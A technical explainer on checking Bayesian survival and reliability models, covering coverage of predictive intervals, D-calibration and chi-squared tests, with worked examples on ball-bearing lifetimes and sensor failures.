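# Checking Bayesian credible intervals for failure times against observed frequencies: coverage calibration and chi-squared tests

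## What is being compared when predicted failure times are checked?

A failure-time model predicts how long something will last, such as a machine part until it breaks or a patient until death or relapse. Engineers call this reliability analysis and medical statisticians call it survival analysis, but the mathematics is the same. A Bayesian failure-time model assigns probabilities to ranges of time, so each unit gets, for example, a range that should contain its failure time with 90% probability. Checking the model means comparing these probabilities with observed failures, for example by testing whether, over many units, about 90% of failures fell inside their 90% ranges.

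A maintenance team needs to replace ball bearings (rings of steel balls that let a shaft turn with little friction) before they break and stop the machine, but not so early that it scraps good parts. Bearings of the same type under the same load break at very different times. *Statistical Investigation of the Fatigue Life of Deep-Groove Ball Bearings* (Lieblein and Zelen, 1956) analysed endurance tests of 4,948 bearings that four manufacturers had run in 213 groups. Twenty-three of those lifetimes have since become a standard data set. They range from 17.88 million to 173.40 million revolutions, as listed in *Bayesian prediction of minimal repair times of a series system* (2015).

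### The predicted curve and its intervals

The failure time T is the time from a defined start until the event of interest happens to a unit. It can be measured in hours, months or revolutions. Chen (2024) stresses in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* that the start needs to be defined carefully. For a bearing, the start could be manufacture or installation, and the team has to pick one and use it consistently.

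The survival function S(t) is the predicted probability that the failure time is later than t. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0. The time at which it crosses 0.5 is the median life, and the time at which it crosses 0.9 is what the bearing industry calls L10, the life that 10% of bearings fail to reach. For the 23 bearings, a reasonable curve is

S(t) = exp(−(t/81)²), with t in millions of revolutions.

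This is the best-fitting member of the Rayleigh family, a one-parameter family of curves for parts that wear out. It puts L10 at 26.3 million revolutions and the median at 67.4 million. (These figures, like the other worked numbers below, are illustrations calculated from the 23 published lives.)

A Bayesian model would not fix the 81 in advance. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters expressing what the team knew before seeing the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the observed lives to give the posterior, the updated distribution over the same parameters. Averaging the survival curves over the posterior gives a single predictive curve, which serves as S in everything that follows. The prior matters most when failures are few. *Specifying Prior Distributions in Reliability Applications* (Tian, Lewis-Beck and colleagues, 2022) describes a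 fleet in which six bearing cages had fractured and 1,697 were still running. A conventional confidence interval for the fraction that would fail by 8,000 hours ran from 0.026 to 0.9999, too wide to be useful. Engineers who know that the part wears out can choose a prior that favours curves on which the failure rate rises with age.

A credible interval is a range that holds a stated share of a Bayesian model's probability for an unknown quantity, such as a parameter or a failure time. Only an interval for the failure time itself, called a predictive interval, should contain observed failure times at its stated rate. A central interval leaves equal probability below and above it, so the central 90% interval for a bearing's failure time runs from the time when the survival probability S is 0.95 to the time when it is 0.05.

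Nominal coverage is the share of outcomes the intervals should contain, and observed coverage is the share they did contain. The Rayleigh curve gives the following for the 23 bearings.

| Nominal coverage | Central interval (million revolutions) | Lives inside | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43.4 to 95.4 | 12 of 23 | 52% |
| 80% | 26.3 to 122.9 | 19 of 23 | 83% |
| 90% | 18.3 to 140.2 | 21 of 23 | 91% |

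The agreement is close, though the same 23 lives supplied the curve, which flatters it.

### One number per bearing

A simpler method is to evaluate each bearing's predicted survival function at the time T when it actually failed, which gives a survival value u = S(T). A bearing that failed at 105.84 million revolutions has u = 0.18, meaning that its predicted chance of lasting longer was 18%. An early failure gives a u near 1 and a late failure gives a u near 0. This direction is easy to reverse by mistake. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, at one point describe patients with u above 0.5 as having outlived the predicted median, when those patients died before it.

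If the model is right, u is uniform, meaning every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The proof assumes only that S falls continuously, without flat stretches.

1. Pick any number v between 0 and 1, and let t_v be the time at which S(t_v) = v.
2. Because S falls as time passes, u is at most v exactly when the bearing lasts until t_v or longer.
3. If the model is right, the probability of lasting that long is S(t_v), which is v.
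4. So the probability that u is at most v equals v, for every v. That is the definition of a uniform distribution on the range from 0 to 1.

The team can pool u values from units with different survival curves. A lightly loaded bearing and a heavily loaded one, for example, can have quite different curves, but each yields a uniform u if its own curve is right. Haider and colleagues illustrate this with four cancer patients, each with a different predicted curve, whose survival values were 0.847, 0.598, 0.304 and 0.128, one in each quarter of the range from 0 to 1.

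Central intervals translate directly into this scale. The central interval of level p runs from the time at which S = (1 + p)/2 to the time at which S = (1 − p)/2. So it contains T exactly when u lies between (1 − p)/2 and (1 + p)/2. Double everything and subtract 1, and the condition becomes −p ≤ 2u − 1 ≤ p, or

|2u − 1| ≤ p.

For the bearing with u = 0.18, |2u − 1| is 0.64, so the failure time falls outside the 50% interval but inside the 80% and 90% intervals. This check doesn't require calculating the interval limits. If the model is correct, u is uniform, so |2u − 1| is uniform too and is at most p with probability p. The coverage of central intervals therefore depends only on how the u values are distributed.

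### Bearings that never broke

All of this assumes that the team knows T, which it often does not. Suppose a mechanic replaces a working bearing after 60 million revolutions during a scheduled overhaul. The bearing is censored, meaning that the team knows only that its failure time exceeds 60 million revolutions. On the Rayleigh curve S(60) is 0.58, so this bearing's u is below 0.58. Its failure might have fallen inside the central 50% interval, which ends at 95.4 million revolutions, or beyond it.

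Most bearings are never observed to fail. *RULSurv* (Lillelund, Pannullo and colleagues, 2024) cites figures from the manufacturer SKF that about 90% of industrial bearings outlive the equipment around them, most of the others are replaced as a precaution, and only around 0.5% are replaced because they failed. In the eight patient data sets that Haider and colleagues used, between 17% and 86% of the patients were censored. Leaving out censored units does not solve the problem, because the ones still running tend to be the long-lived ones. The reason for removal also matters, because a bearing removed when it started to vibrate was probably close to breaking, while one removed on a fixed date was probably typical of its age.

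*A New Family of Asymmetric Distributions for Modeling Light-Tailed and Right-Skewed Data* (2017) repeats a remark by the statistician Caroni that the original data for the 23 classic lifetimes were censored and that later users forgot this. The paper still follows custom and treats the lifetimes as complete, as do the calculations above.

### What a test can conclude

Even if the model is right, observed coverage will almost never equal nominal coverage exactly, because chance affects the results in a sample of only 23 bearings. A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when the mismatch is too large to attribute to chance. The p-value is the probability that, if the model is right, the mismatch would be at least as large as the one observed. By convention, analysts reject the model when the p-value is below 0.05.

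Suppose only 17 of the 23 lives had fallen inside their 90% intervals and six had fallen outside. If the intervals really had 90% coverage and the bearings failed independently, six or more lives would fall outside about 2% of the time, so the team would reject the model. Pearson's chi-squared test applies the same logic to several counts at once. It squares the gap between each observed and expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results.

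Power is the probability that a test rejects a wrong model. Suppose the team's 90% intervals are too narrow and really contain only 80% of failures. With 23 bearings, the chance of getting the six or more misses needed for rejection is then about 31%. The test would therefore fail to reject the overconfident model about seven times in ten, so a result of "not rejected" would be very weak evidence that the intervals are well calibrated.

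*Pitman closest equivariant estimators under multivariate scale and location--scale models* (2026) fits the Rayleigh model used above to the 23 bearings and reports a p-value of 0.78 from a chi-squared test. *Bayesian prediction of minimal repair times of a series system* fits a two-parameter version to the same data, in which lives start from some minimum instead of zero, and reports a p-value of 0.33 from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between predicted and observed cumulative shares. Neither test rejects its curve, but the curves disagree about early failures, which matter to a maintenance team. The fitted minimum in the second is 17.88 million revolutions, the shortest life in the data, so that curve rules out any earlier failure, while the first curve gives a probability of about 5% that a bearing fails before then. Their L10 values, calculated from the published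 parameters, are 26 million and 39 million revolutions, so a team that replaced bearings at L10 would run them 50% longer under the second curve.

Some published work treats a high p-value as stronger evidence than this allows. Haider and colleagues advise a patient to believe a predicted curve whenever the test returns a p-value above 0.05. *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* (2024) takes p-values above 0.05 to indicate proper calibration and lower ones to indicate worse calibration. But when a model is exactly right, its p-values are spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so 0.9 is no better a result than 0.2. Haider and colleagues note elsewhere in their paper that p-values are not meant for ranking models.

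### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the bearings with a 70% predicted chance of lasting the year should last the year. Discrimination is the ability to rank units correctly, so that the bearings with the shortest predicted lives break first. The usual measure is the concordance index, the share of comparable pairs that the model puts in the right order. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

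A model can be well calibrated without ranking units well, and it can rank them well without being well calibrated. Analysts build the Kaplan–Meier survival curve by counting how many units outlast each observed failure, and it gives every unit in a group the same prediction. Haider and colleagues found that it passed their test of whether the survival values are uniform on all eight of their data sets, with a p-value of 1.000 each time. Its concordance is 0.5 by construction, because every patient gets the same prediction. A maintenance team could use such a curve to budget for next year's spare bearings, but not to decide which machine to open first.

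Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model that predicts every event time to be twice its true value still ranks the events correctly, but its predicted times are useless. They reviewed 92 survival-analysis papers from 2023 to 2025 and judged that about 72% used measures that did not fit the paper's stated aim. Often, these papers used ranking measures to support claims about predicted times or probabilities.

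Doubling the scale of the bearing curve from 81 to 162 doubles every predicted life, but it affects some intervals more than others. The central 50% interval then contains 7 of the 23 lives instead of 12, and the 80% interval contains 14 instead of 19. The 90% interval still contains 20 (87%), which is well within chance variation. A team that checked only its 90% intervals would have missed the error, which is a good reason to compare nominal and observed coverage at several levels, as *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) does at 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%.

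## Which credible interval should contain the observed failure time?

A Bayesian failure-time model gives intervals for several unknown quantities. After testing a batch of sensors, a factory might want to know how long such sensors last on average, what share will survive 100 hours, or when the sensor on a particular pump will fail. The average and the share describe the whole population, so uncertainty about them shrinks as data accumulate. The failure time of a single sensor also depends on chance, which more data cannot remove. An interval for the average life can therefore be correct and still contain few individual failure times. *Confidence, credibility and prediction* (Aitkin and Liu, 2018) treats interval statements about parameters and the prediction of new values as separate problems.

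### From the posterior to a failure time

Write θ for the model's parameters. The predictive distribution averages the model over the posterior:

p(t | data) = ∫ p(t | θ) p(θ | data) dθ

The term p(t | θ) describes the variation between units that would remain if the parameters were known, and p(θ | data) is the remaining uncertainty about the parameters. For most models the integral has no formula, so software approximates it by sampling:

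1. Draw a parameter value from the posterior.
2. Draw a failure time from the model with that parameter value.
3. Repeat several thousand times and take the 5% and 95% quantiles of the failure times. They are the limits of the central 90% predictive interval.

Skipping step 2 gives an interval for a parameter instead of the failure time. This mistake is easy to make because the output of step 1 already looks like a finished set of draws.

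To see how much this matters, suppose the sensors fail at a constant rate λ, so that S(t) = exp(−λt) and the mean life is 1/λ. This is the exponential model, which suits parts that don't wear out. The sensors run for a combined 1,000 hours and 10 of them fail. The calculation below uses a prior proportional to 1/λ, a common choice that adds very little information.

1. The probability of the data is proportional to λ¹⁰ exp(−1000λ). Multiplying by the prior gives λ⁹ exp(−1000λ), which is the shape of a gamma distribution, Gamma(10, 1000). Its mean is 0.01 failures per hour.
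2. The 5% and 95% quantiles of this distribution are 0.00543 and 0.01571 failures per hour. Their reciprocals give a 90% credible interval for the mean life of 64 to 184 hours.
3. Averaging exp(−λt) over the posterior gives the predictive survival function S(t) = (1000/(1000 + t))¹⁰.
4. This function is 0.539 at 64 hours and 0.184 at 184 hours. The interval for the mean life therefore contains only about 36% of new failure times.
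5. Solving S(t) = 0.95 and S(t) = 0.05 gives the 90% predictive interval, 5 to 349 hours.

A hundred times as much data makes the difference starker.

| 90% interval for | After 10 failures in 1,000 hours | New failures inside | After 1,000 failures in 100,000 hours | New failures inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean life | 64 to 184 hours | 36% | 95 to 105 hours | 4% |
| Median life | 44 to 128 hours | 35% | 66 to 73 hours | 4% |
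| Failure time | 5 to 349 hours | 90% | 5 to 300 hours | 90% |

An analyst who checked the credible interval for the mean life against individual failure times would reject even a correct model, and the model would appear worse calibrated the more data it had been fitted to.

### Bands around a survival curve

The same confusion can arise with Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over each weight (an adjustable number inside the network) instead of a single value. Each draw of the weights gives a different survival curve for the same patient. *Using Bayesian Neural Networks to Select Features and Compute Credible Intervals* (Qi, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) puts credible intervals around each patient's curve so that clinicians can judge how confident the model is. *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* plots similar bands. For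 one breast cancer patient, two training methods gave similar median survival times but bands of different widths.

The 90% band for the share of all sensors that outlast 100 hours runs from 0.21 to 0.58, and the average curve is at 0.39. A single sensor's outcome is 1 if it outlasts 100 hours and 0 if it does not, so it cannot fall inside the band.

Published wording leaves it unclear which quantity the intervals should contain. In its appendix, *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* describes coverage calibration as comparing nominal and observed coverage at levels from 10% to 90%, and states that a 90% interval "should cover an individual's likelihood of an event with a probability of 90%". Taken literally, this makes the target a probability, the height of the patient's true survival curve. But the main text describes credible intervals as enclosing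 a share of the predictive distribution, which suggests that the target is the survival time.

Directly testing credible intervals for the survival curve requires simulated patients, because nobody observes a real patient's true survival probability. The nearest substitute in real data is the surviving fraction of a group of similar patients, which has its own sampling error. Testing intervals for the failure time only requires counting how many observed times fall inside their predictive intervals.

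The worst option is to mix the two by reading times off the edges of the band and then counting the failures between them. For the sensors, the edges cross a survival probability of 0.5 at 44 and 128 hours, so about 35% of failures would fall between them. A histogram of "predicted survival times" carries a similar risk if the predicted time is the median of the curve, as it is in that paper. If the histogram has one median per draw of the weights, it shows uncertainty about the median and leaves out most of the variation between patients.

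### Why coverage should match at all

Although a Bayesian probability expresses a degree of belief, 90% predictive intervals should contain 90% of outcomes on average if the prior and model are correct. To see why, suppose the failure rate comes from the prior, and the test data and the next failure time come from the model with that rate. Given any data set, the next failure time follows the predictive distribution, so the 90% predictive interval contains it with probability 90%. Since this holds for every data set, it also holds on average over all of them. The same argument works for a parameter and its credible interval.

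The guarantee depends on the prior and the model being right. It also holds only on average over the prior, not for each parameter value, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) stresses. *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* (Rubin, 2019) illustrates this with a simulation in which an analyst lists the possible truths, generates many data sets under each one, and records how often the interval contains the right answer. A strict frequentist wants at least nominal coverage for every possible truth. An exact Bayesian interval guarantees only that coverage averages to the nominal level when each truth is weighted by its prior probability. *Bayesianly Justifiable and Relevant Frequency Calculations for the Applied Statistician* (Rubin, 1984) had argued that applied Bayesians should do frequency calculations as well as apply Bayes' theorem to one chosen model.

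In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved a related result for forecasters who see each outcome before making the next prediction. For example, a weather forecaster might give a 75% credible interval every day for tomorrow's maximum temperature in Denver. Whatever has happened so far, the forecaster assigns a probability of 75% to the next interval containing the observed temperature. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, the successes therefore behave like independent tosses of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and the long-run coverage is certain to be 75%. Dawid's theorem extends this to any subset of days, as long as the choice to include a day does not depend on that day's outcome. If the forecaster's statistical model includes the true distribution and the prior rules out none of the model's parameter values, the forecasts will in fact be calibrated in the long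 run.

A forecaster who does not see the outcomes, and who regards the events as interchangeable, should expect to be calibrated only if the events are also independent (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*). Failure-time models often break this condition. Suppose the factory fits the sensor model once and uses it to predict the failure times of 500 new sensors. All 500 predictions depend on the same uncertain failure rate. If the true rate is one failure per 184 hours, the interval from 5 to 349 hours will contain 82% of failure times in the long run. If it is one per 82 hours, the interval will contain 93%. Both rates are plausible under the posterior, and the average coverage over the whole posterior is 90%. A test that treats the 500 outcomes as independent could therefore reject a model whose prior, form and computation are all correct, because 10 failures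 leave the rate uncertain.

### How coverage breaks down

In *Approximate posterior recalibration*, Cai, Greengard and colleagues (2026) attribute calibration failures to a wrong prior, a wrong model of the data, or faulty computation.

The 23 ball bearings show how a wrong model affects coverage. Bearings wear out, but the exponential model assumes a constant failure rate. If an analyst fits it anyway with the same 1/λ prior, the 50% predictive interval runs from 21 million to 103 million revolutions and contains 17 of the 23 lives (74%). The 80% and 90% intervals contain all 23. The intervals are too wide because the model puts too much probability on very early and very late failures. A wrong model can also make intervals too narrow, for example when it leaves out a real difference between suppliers.

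A poor prior also distorts coverage. Suppose the factory bases its prior on an older sensor that failed 20 times in 1,000 hours, and the new sensor has a true mean life of 100 hours, twice that of the old one. After the 10 new failures in 1,000 hours, the 90% predictive interval runs from 3 to 210 hours and contains 84% of new failures. After 100 failures in 10,000 hours, it runs from 5 to 278 hours and contains 89%. The averaging argument still holds because, under the old sensor's prior, a failure rate as low as the true one had a probability of only about 0.3%, so poor coverage there hardly affects the average.

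Large models are especially prone to computational error because analysts cannot compute an exact posterior over thousands of network weights and must approximate it. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually normal, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness heavily penalises an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has almost none, but only lightly for leaving out regions that the posterior covers, so the approximation tends to be too narrow.

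Cai and colleagues tested variational intervals on a standard problem about coaching programmes in eight schools. They had to widen the intervals for the average effect by a factor of about 2.4 to 2.6 to reach nominal coverage. On a normal approximation, a 90% interval that needs to be 2.5 times as wide contains the true value only about half the time. Doubling the width would not have been enough, because the approximate posteriors were also off-centre, by amounts that varied between simulated data sets.

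Failure-time intervals can hide this kind of error. In the extreme case, the approximation shrinks the sensors' posterior to a single value, λ = 0.01. The credible interval for the mean life then has no width and almost certainly misses the true value. But the predictive interval only shrinks from 5–349 hours to 5–300 hours, and it still contains about 88% of new failures, because most of its width comes from chance variation between sensors. The loss of coverage would be larger for a patient unlike any in the training data, because uncertainty about the weights should make up more of the spread.

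Monte Carlo dropout needs fewer trainable parameters than variational inference. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time and treats each pass through the network as a draw from the posterior. On a large set of intensive-care records, the dropout network in *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* had 2,882 trainable parameters, against 5,700 for variational inference. Among the drawbacks the paper lists, dropout gives no actual posterior, matches variational inference only under certain assumptions, and produces uncertainty estimates that depend on the dropout rate. The analyst picks that rate, and the experiments tried 10%, 20% and 50%. Changing it can widen or narrow the intervals without any new evidence about patients, so there is no general reason to expect the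 intervals to have nominal coverage.

### Does a degree of belief owe anything to frequencies?

Some Bayesians would reject the check itself. In the subjective tradition of Leonard Savage, Dennis Lindley and Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and the basic requirement is coherence: the person would not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, points out that this requires very little, since someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one is coherent.

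Kadane also argues that no finite run of misses contradicts a claim about an infinite sequence. A forecaster who has already worked out how to respond to every possible observation has no reason to start again when one of them occurs. Kadane and Lichtenstein conclude that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced.

Dawid sees the theorem as a problem for this position. It implies that coherent forecasters must give zero probability to their own miscalibration, although real forecasters are often miscalibrated and sensible ones know it. If misses accumulate, Dawid argues, the forecaster should distrust the whole distribution and modify or replace it. He concedes that doing so is incoherent and that the replacement might perform no better. Oakes (1985) strengthened the case for checking by showing that no forecasting method can guarantee its own calibration in advance, because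 for any method one can describe a world in which events given a probability of, say, 30% happen at some other rate.

The subjectivist objection has little force for failure-time models. Dawid notes that the dilemma is harmless when the forecaster is a constructed system, such as a diagnostic program tuned on past patients, because its users trusted it only provisionally. Similarly, a maintenance team has no stake in the coherence of its software, and it loses money if the 90% intervals miss 30% of failures. Rubin argues more generally that a procedure's origin is irrelevant to how often its intervals contain the true value, and recommends using Bayesian models to construct procedures and frequency calculations to evaluate them. Little, in *Calibrated Bayes inference*, calls this approach "Calibrated Bayes".

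### Checking the computation by simulation

The averaging argument also gives a way to test inference software without data from real failures. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) describe the procedure in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*.

1. Draw a parameter value from the prior.
2. Simulate a data set from the model with that value.
3. Run the inference software on the simulated data and collect, for example, 100 posterior draws.
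4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the value from step 1. This count is the rank, a whole number from 0 to 100.
5. Repeat many times and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the software is correct and the draws are independent, every rank is equally likely and the histogram is flat, apart from chance variation. A U shape means the computed posteriors are too narrow on average, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a tilt means they are shifted to one side. Talts and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated data sets for most of their examples. On a simple linear regression, variational inference gave clearly wrong posteriors for the slope, while Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method, passed the check. In another example, they drew parameters from a prior with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted the model with a prior standard deviation of 1, and the histogram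 was U-shaped. The method can therefore detect when software uses a different prior from the one the analyst intended, but it cannot show that the intended prior is a good one.

The basic version can miss even computational errors. If a bug makes the software ignore the data and return draws from the prior, the check won't detect it, because the value from step 1 also comes from the prior and all the ranks are still equally likely. Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, fix this by also ranking quantities that depend on the data. They recommend the likelihood (the probability of the simulated data under each parameter value) as especially useful.

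Cai and colleagues show that drawing the parameters in step 1 from the posterior instead, to concentrate the simulations on values that fit the real data, can make exact computation look faulty. In a simple normal model with one observation equal to 1, the correct posterior has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.71. Adjusting it to pass the altered check would shift the mean to 0.75 and cut the standard deviation to 0.61, making the posterior overconfident.

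Talts and colleagues describe simulation-based calibration as "limited exclusively to the computational aspect" of an analysis. Because the simulated data always come from the model under test, the procedure cannot show that real units behave differently. Correct software for the exponential model would produce flat histograms, but applying it to the 23 bearings would still give a 50% interval that contained 74% of their lives.

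## How does Pearson's chi-squared test compare coverage with its nominal level?

Checking the model itself requires data from real failures. Suppose the sensor factory stops updating its model and then runs 200 new sensors until they all fail. If the 90% predictive intervals are right, about 180 failure times should fall inside them, but the engineers count 158. They also have counts for the 80% intervals, the 70% intervals and so on. None of these counts will exactly match its expected value. Pearson's chi-squared test combines the gaps into one statistic with one p-value.

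### From counts to a p-value

The test sorts the outcomes into classes called cells. Each cell has an observed count O and an expected count E, which is the number of units times the probability that the model gives to the cell. The statistic is

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E.

With two cells, inside and outside the 90% interval, the sensors have observed counts of 158 and 42 and expected counts of 180 and 20. The statistic is 22²/180 + 22²/20 = 2.7 + 24.2 = 26.9. Both cells differ from their expected counts by 22 sensors, but the outer cell adds more to the statistic because 22 extra failures more than double the expected 20.

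To turn 26.9 into a p-value, the engineers need the distribution of X² when the model is right, which has a short derivation for k cells.

1. Imagine that the number of sensors on test were itself random, following a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events). The cell counts would then be independent of each other, and each would have a variance equal to its expected count E.
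2. So (O − E)/√E would have mean 0 and variance 1. When E is large, it would be close to a standard normal variable.
3. The chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom is, by definition, the distribution of the sum of k squared independent standard normal variables. X² would follow it approximately.
4. In fact the factory tests exactly n sensors, so the gaps O − E must add up to zero, and any k − 1 of them determine the last. This constraint removes one degree of freedom and leaves k − 1.

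Two cells therefore give one degree of freedom. If the intervals had 90% coverage, a value of 26.9 or more would have a probability of about 2 in 10 million, so the engineers can reject that hypothesis.

A chi-squared distribution has a mean equal to its degrees of freedom and a variance of twice that. X² has this mean when the model is correct. In a cell with probability p, the squared difference between the observed and expected counts averages np(1 − p), and dividing by the expected count np leaves 1 − p. The probabilities add up to 1, so the sum over k cells averages k − 1, which is the degrees of freedom. With ten cells, X² for a correct model averages 9 and exceeds 16.9 about 5% of the time.

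### What the test assumes

The test assumes that the outcomes are independent. Suppose the 200 sensors sit in pairs on 100 pumps, and both sensors in a pair always fail at the same moment. Every count is then double what 100 independent sensors would give. The squared gaps between observed and expected counts are four times as large and the expected counts twice as large, so X² doubles. With ten cells, X² would then average 18 for a correct model, and the test would reject that model about 49% of the time instead of 5%. Outcomes are also dependent when their predictions share one uncertain failure rate.

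Step 4 requires the gaps to add up to zero, which they do only if every outcome falls into exactly one cell.

The entries must be counts of units because X² has to grow with the amount of evidence. When 90% intervals contain 79% of failures, X² is 13.4 for 79 out of 100 sensors, 26.9 for 158 out of 200 and 268.9 for 1,580 out of 2,000. Using percentages instead would give the same X² for all three samples.

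The engineers must also fix the model and the cells before they look at the test data. If they tune the model to the same 200 sensors, the gaps shrink and the usual degrees of freedom no longer apply. If they look at nine interval levels and then test only the one that looks worst, they will reject correct models more than 5% of the time. The normal approximation in step 2 works only if the expected counts are not too small.

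### D-calibration

Haider and colleagues applied Pearson's test to the survival values u = S(T) and named the result D-calibration (distributional calibration). They start with a single survival curve for a whole group of patients with stage-4 stomach cancer. The curve gave a median survival time of 11 months and a 75% chance of surviving more than 4 months. With 1,000 new patients, one could check whether about 500 lived at least 11 months and about 750 lived more than 4.

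This direct check is impossible when a model gives each patient a different curve, because each curve then has only one patient. Analysts can still pool the survival values across patients. When every failure is observed, the test has four steps.

1. Calculate u for each unit. If the model supplies draws from the predictive distribution, u is the share of draws later than the actual failure.
2. Count how many values of u fall between 0 and 0.1, between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on up to 1.
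3. Set the expected count in each of the ten cells to n/10.
4. Calculate X² = (10/n) Σ (O − n/10)² and compare it with the chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom.

Pearson's test does not require ten cells. Haider and colleagues chose that number to match the usual practice in the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which checks predictions for one fixed time, such as the probability of surviving five years. That test sorts patients by predicted probability, divides them into ten equal groups and compares the actual number of deaths in each group, O, with the predicted number, E. Each group contributes (O − E)²/(E(1 − p)), where p is the group's average predicted probability of death. This is Pearson's statistic for the two cells "died" and "survived". D-calibration instead checks the whole survival curve, using each patient's predicted survival probability at the time they died.

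For the 200 sensors, suppose the ten cells, from the smallest u to the largest, contain 33, 19, 18, 16, 15, 15, 16, 17, 19 and 32 failures. The expected count in each cell is 20. The squared differences from 20 add up to 410, so X² = 410/20 = 20.5 and the p-value is 0.015. Most of X² comes from the first cell (late failures) and the last (early failures), which both contain more failures than the model predicted.

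The formula is correct only for counts, a requirement that is easy to overlook in software documentation. The page for the D-calibration measure in mlr3proba, an R package for evaluating survival predictions, gives the formula in step 4 but describes the observed entries as proportions. With proportions, 200 perfectly uniform survival values would give 0.1 in each cell where the expected count is 20, and the statistic would be 198 instead of 0.

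A small difference between two models' statistics cannot show which is better calibrated, though the same page recommends the model with the smaller statistic on that basis. Across repeated samples, a correct model's statistic has a standard deviation of about 4.2, so two equally good models can easily have statistics of 6 and 12.

### Coverage calibration

Coverage calibration uses Pearson's chi-squared test to compare the observed coverage of credible intervals with their nominal coverage, at levels from 10% to 90%. *Efficient Training of Probabilistic Neural Networks for Survival Analysis* adopts the test, shortens its name to C-calibration, and credits it to Qi and colleagues' 2023 work on Bayesian neural networks.

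The table below gives these coverages for the sensors as counts. The last column gives the number of failures that fall inside each interval but outside the next smaller one.

| Nominal coverage | Expected inside | Observed inside | Added since previous level (20 expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| 20% | 40 | 30 | 16 |
| 30% | 60 | 46 | 16 |
| 40% | 80 | 62 | 16 |
| 50% | 100 | 79 | 17 |
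| 60% | 120 | 97 | 18 |
| 70% | 140 | 115 | 18 |
| 80% | 160 | 135 | 20 |
| 90% | 180 | 158 | 23 |
| Outside the 90% interval | | | 42 |

Observed coverage is too low at every level, so the intervals are too narrow. We would see roughly this pattern if the logarithms of the failure times were normally distributed with a standard deviation 1.3 times what the model assumed.

Pearson's formula can't be applied directly to the two middle columns because their counts overlap. Central intervals are nested, meaning each lies inside the next, so a sensor that fails inside its 10% interval also fails inside the other eight and is counted nine times. A sensor that fails inside its 90% interval but outside its 80% interval is counted once, and the 42 sensors that fail outside their 90% intervals are not counted at all. The nine observed counts add up to 736 and the nine expected counts to 900, but step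 4 of the derivation requires the two totals to be equal.

The last column avoids the problem by sorting the sensors by |2u − 1|, the lowest level at which the central interval contains the failure. The first cell contains values up to 0.1, the second contains values from 0.1 to 0.2, and so on up to the tenth, which contains values above 0.9. Each sensor falls into one cell, and for a correct model each cell has probability 0.1. The second cell covers failure times inside the 20% interval but outside the 10% interval, which form a strip on each side of the 10% interval.

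The ten squared gaps are 36, 16, 16, 16, 9, 4, 4, 0, 9 and 484. They add up to 594, so X² = 594/20 = 29.7. With 9 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0005. The outermost cell contributes 24.2 of the 29.7.

This is a stronger rejection than the D-calibration result for the same sensors. Coverage cells pool very early and very late failures, so the excess at both ends falls in a single cell. D-calibration splits the excess between two cells, where less extreme failures dilute it.

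### What the overlap does to the distribution

Applying Pearson's formula to the nested counts gives a statistic that does not follow a chi-squared distribution. An analyst who overlooked the overlap would probably subtract one from the nine levels and use 8 degrees of freedom, which give a mean of 8 and a variance of 16. The statistic's true mean and variance, for a correct model and a large sample, follow from a short calculation.

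1. Let p_j = j/10 be the nominal coverage at level j, for j from 1 to 9, and let C_j be the number of failures inside that interval. Define Z_j = (C_j − np_j)/√(np_j), so that the nested statistic is the sum of the nine Z_j².
2. The mean of Z_j² is 1 − p_j, as for any single cell. The nine means are 0.9, 0.8 and so on down to 0.1, and they add up to 4.5.
3. Take two levels with p_i smaller than p_j. Every failure inside the smaller interval is also inside the larger one, so the covariance of C_i and C_j is np_i(1 − p_j). The covariance of Z_i and Z_j is therefore √(p_i/p_j) × (1 − p_j).
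4. For normal variables with mean zero, the covariance of the squares is twice the squared covariance. For Z_i² and Z_j² this is 2(p_i/p_j)(1 − p_j)².
5. Level j contributes its own variance, 2(1 − p_j)², plus twice its covariances with the j − 1 smaller levels. The ratios p_i/p_j add up to (j − 1)/2, so the total contribution is 2j(1 − p_j)².
6. For j from 1 to 9 the contributions are 1.62, 2.56, 2.94, 2.88, 2.50, 1.92, 1.26, 0.64 and 0.18. Their sum is 16.5.

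The nested statistic therefore has about the same variance as a chi-squared variable with 8 degrees of freedom, but its mean is only slightly more than half as large. Subtracting one degree of freedom was wrong in any case, because the nine overlapping counts have no fixed total.

The nested statistic's distribution also differs from a chi-squared distribution in shape. The statistic behaves like a sum of nine squared standard normal variables with unequal weights, whereas a chi-squared distribution weights them all equally. The largest weight is about 2.7, the next is 0.8, and the rest are smaller. Because most of the variation comes from one component, the statistic is usually small and occasionally very large.

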